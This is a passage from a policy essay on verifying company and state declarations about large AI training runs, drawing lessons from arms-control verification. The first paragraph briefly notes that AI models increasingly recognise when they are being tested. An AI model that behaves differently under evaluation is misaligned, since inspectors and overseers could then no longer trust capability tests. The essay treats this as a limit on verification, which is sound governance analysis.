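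Listing the largest run also lets inspectors confirm it by testing its code, data and checkpoints. If the company's best product seems far too capable to have come from that run, they can ask where it came from. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests testing models for unexplained gains in capability, but warns that researchers cannot yet reliably predict capability from training inputs, and that models increasingly recognise tests. A surprising result would therefore justify questions but could not prove that there was a hidden run.

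Governments could exempt small developers from these requirements. At the speeds assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 8,000 chips one year, or 2,000 chips four years, so the exemption could cover any company that has never controlled the equivalent of 2,000 such chips, including rented ones. Governments could check this against the records of chip sellers and cloud companies, whereas the exemptions in current AI laws depend largely on what a company says it has trained.

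#### Who signs, and after what inquiry

The company should answer for a false declaration even if its executives did not know it was false. Gaffney made the same argument about the SS-23s. He said that if Washington accepted that Soviet leaders had not known, it would be accepting that a government is not responsible for what its own parts do. He was arguing against the treaties of the day, but the principle is sound. The signer should be punished personally only for lying or failing to ask obvious questions, because otherwise few careful people would take the job.

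To cover state laboratories, a government would need its own version of the declaration, signed by a minister. Personal liability would do little to deter a false declaration, because a government that had ordered a secret training run would not prosecute the minister who denied it. Other governments would have to rely on pressure between states.

Listing the people whom the signers questioned should make the inquiry more than a formality, because investigators can ask each person what they said if the declaration proves false. Someone who schedules jobs on the chips may be willing to keep quiet about a hidden run, but less willing to be named in support of a denial. A cheating executive could leave out an employee who might contradict the denial, but that employee could then point out the omission.

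#### Records and corrections

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* treats records that inspectors can request as easier to introduce than auditors who work inside a company, and probably more acceptable to the company, but as weaker evidence. The duty to preserve records is still the most useful part of the draft in the years before an inspectorate exists. It can't protect records deleted before it takes effect, so governments should impose it when talks open.

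Cost is a poor reason to delete the files. The 300-billion-parameter model in the earlier example cost about $14 million to train. One checkpoint, with all the numbers needed to resume training, might take up 4.2 terabytes. A hundred of them would fit on 210 two-terabyte drives, which would cost about $19,000. Secure storage would cost more, and a company might want to keep far more than a hundred checkpoints, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of training. If a company loses files it had a duty to keep, inspectors should get wider access, but they should not treat the loss as proof of a hidden run, because files sometimes get lost by accident.

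A declaration should allow corrections, but within limits. Hafemeister records that the Soviet Union found errors in its INF data in the summer of 1988 and corrected them, which is what a correction period is for. But Syria often amended its declaration only after inspectors had found something, so the draft protects a company only if it reports an error before anyone else does. A company that cheated could still rush to correct its declaration on hearing that an employee was about to report it, so companies should also have to show how the mistake happened. Deliberate lies would not be protected.

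#### Reports from staff and access on challenge

Publishing the declaration lets employees compare it with what they remember. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go beyond a promise not to punish them by making it a treaty violation to mistreat a whistleblower or disclose a protected identity without authorisation. It would cover reports of both planned and completed violations.

Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. They would want reporting channels that can withstand heavy state surveillance, and interviews held on neutral ground. These conditions are easy to meet for a company in a country with independent courts. An engineer in a secret state laboratory would take a much larger risk, even with a promise of asylum.

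Scher and colleagues would allow challenge inspections on "credible information", and the draft declaration uses a similar test. Somebody has to decide what is credible. If the company or its home government could veto an inspection, they could block access in the most suspicious cases. If any rival could demand one, rivals could use inspections to look for trade secrets. A small panel could decide instead. It could let inspectors start with the logs for the disputed weeks and interviews with the people who scheduled the chips, and go on to sites and models only if the answers were inconsistent.

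Daley wants governments to agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and how to respond to one. He suggests enhanced inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. Inspectors could then recommend a response between ignoring a refusal and declaring the whole agreement over.

### Whether it catches anyone

Critics could fairly say that this declaration burdens honest developers while catching few cheats. In the example of 10,000 developers, more than 9,000 honest ones search their records and sign, but so do 475 of the 500 cheats. Most of the companies that take the inquiry seriously will have nothing to find. Exempting small developers reduces the burden but does not catch any more cheats.

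But a signed declaration, if untrue, is a specific false statement that later evidence can expose and a court or treaty body can punish. There was no such declaration in the SS-23 case. Hyde was still unsure in 1990 whether Soviet officials had ever flatly denied the transfers, and wrote that "if there were no falsehoods, there were deceits". American officials could accuse Moscow of bad faith, but they had no false statement to point to. Similarly, if a company never had to deny a training run and the run later came to light, the company could say that nobody had asked about it.

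A clear accusation can eventually get even a superpower to admit a violation. In 1983 the United States complained that a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty limiting missile defences. The Soviet Union claimed for years that the radar tracked objects in space, but admitted the violation in 1989. UNIDIR attributes the admission partly to the strength of the public evidence and partly to the Soviet wish for further treaties. By contrast, the United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile, but never released the evidence it considered decisive. Russia denied the charge until the treaty ended in 2019.

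Neither dispute concerned a signed statement about the past, but both suggest that being false is not enough for a claim to be exposed. Russia's signed chemical weapons declaration suggests the same. In *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, a State Department paper, Ford (2020) recounts that the United States called the declaration incomplete in reports from 2003 and 2005. By 2010 the United States could no longer tell whether it was complete.

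The reply is therefore much stronger for companies than for powerful states. A prosecutor who learned in 2030 that a company had trained a large model in 2027 could seize its files, question the people named in the annex and charge the executives who signed. A government that had trained the same model in a military laboratory could keep denying it, and its accusers might be unwilling to publish what they knew.
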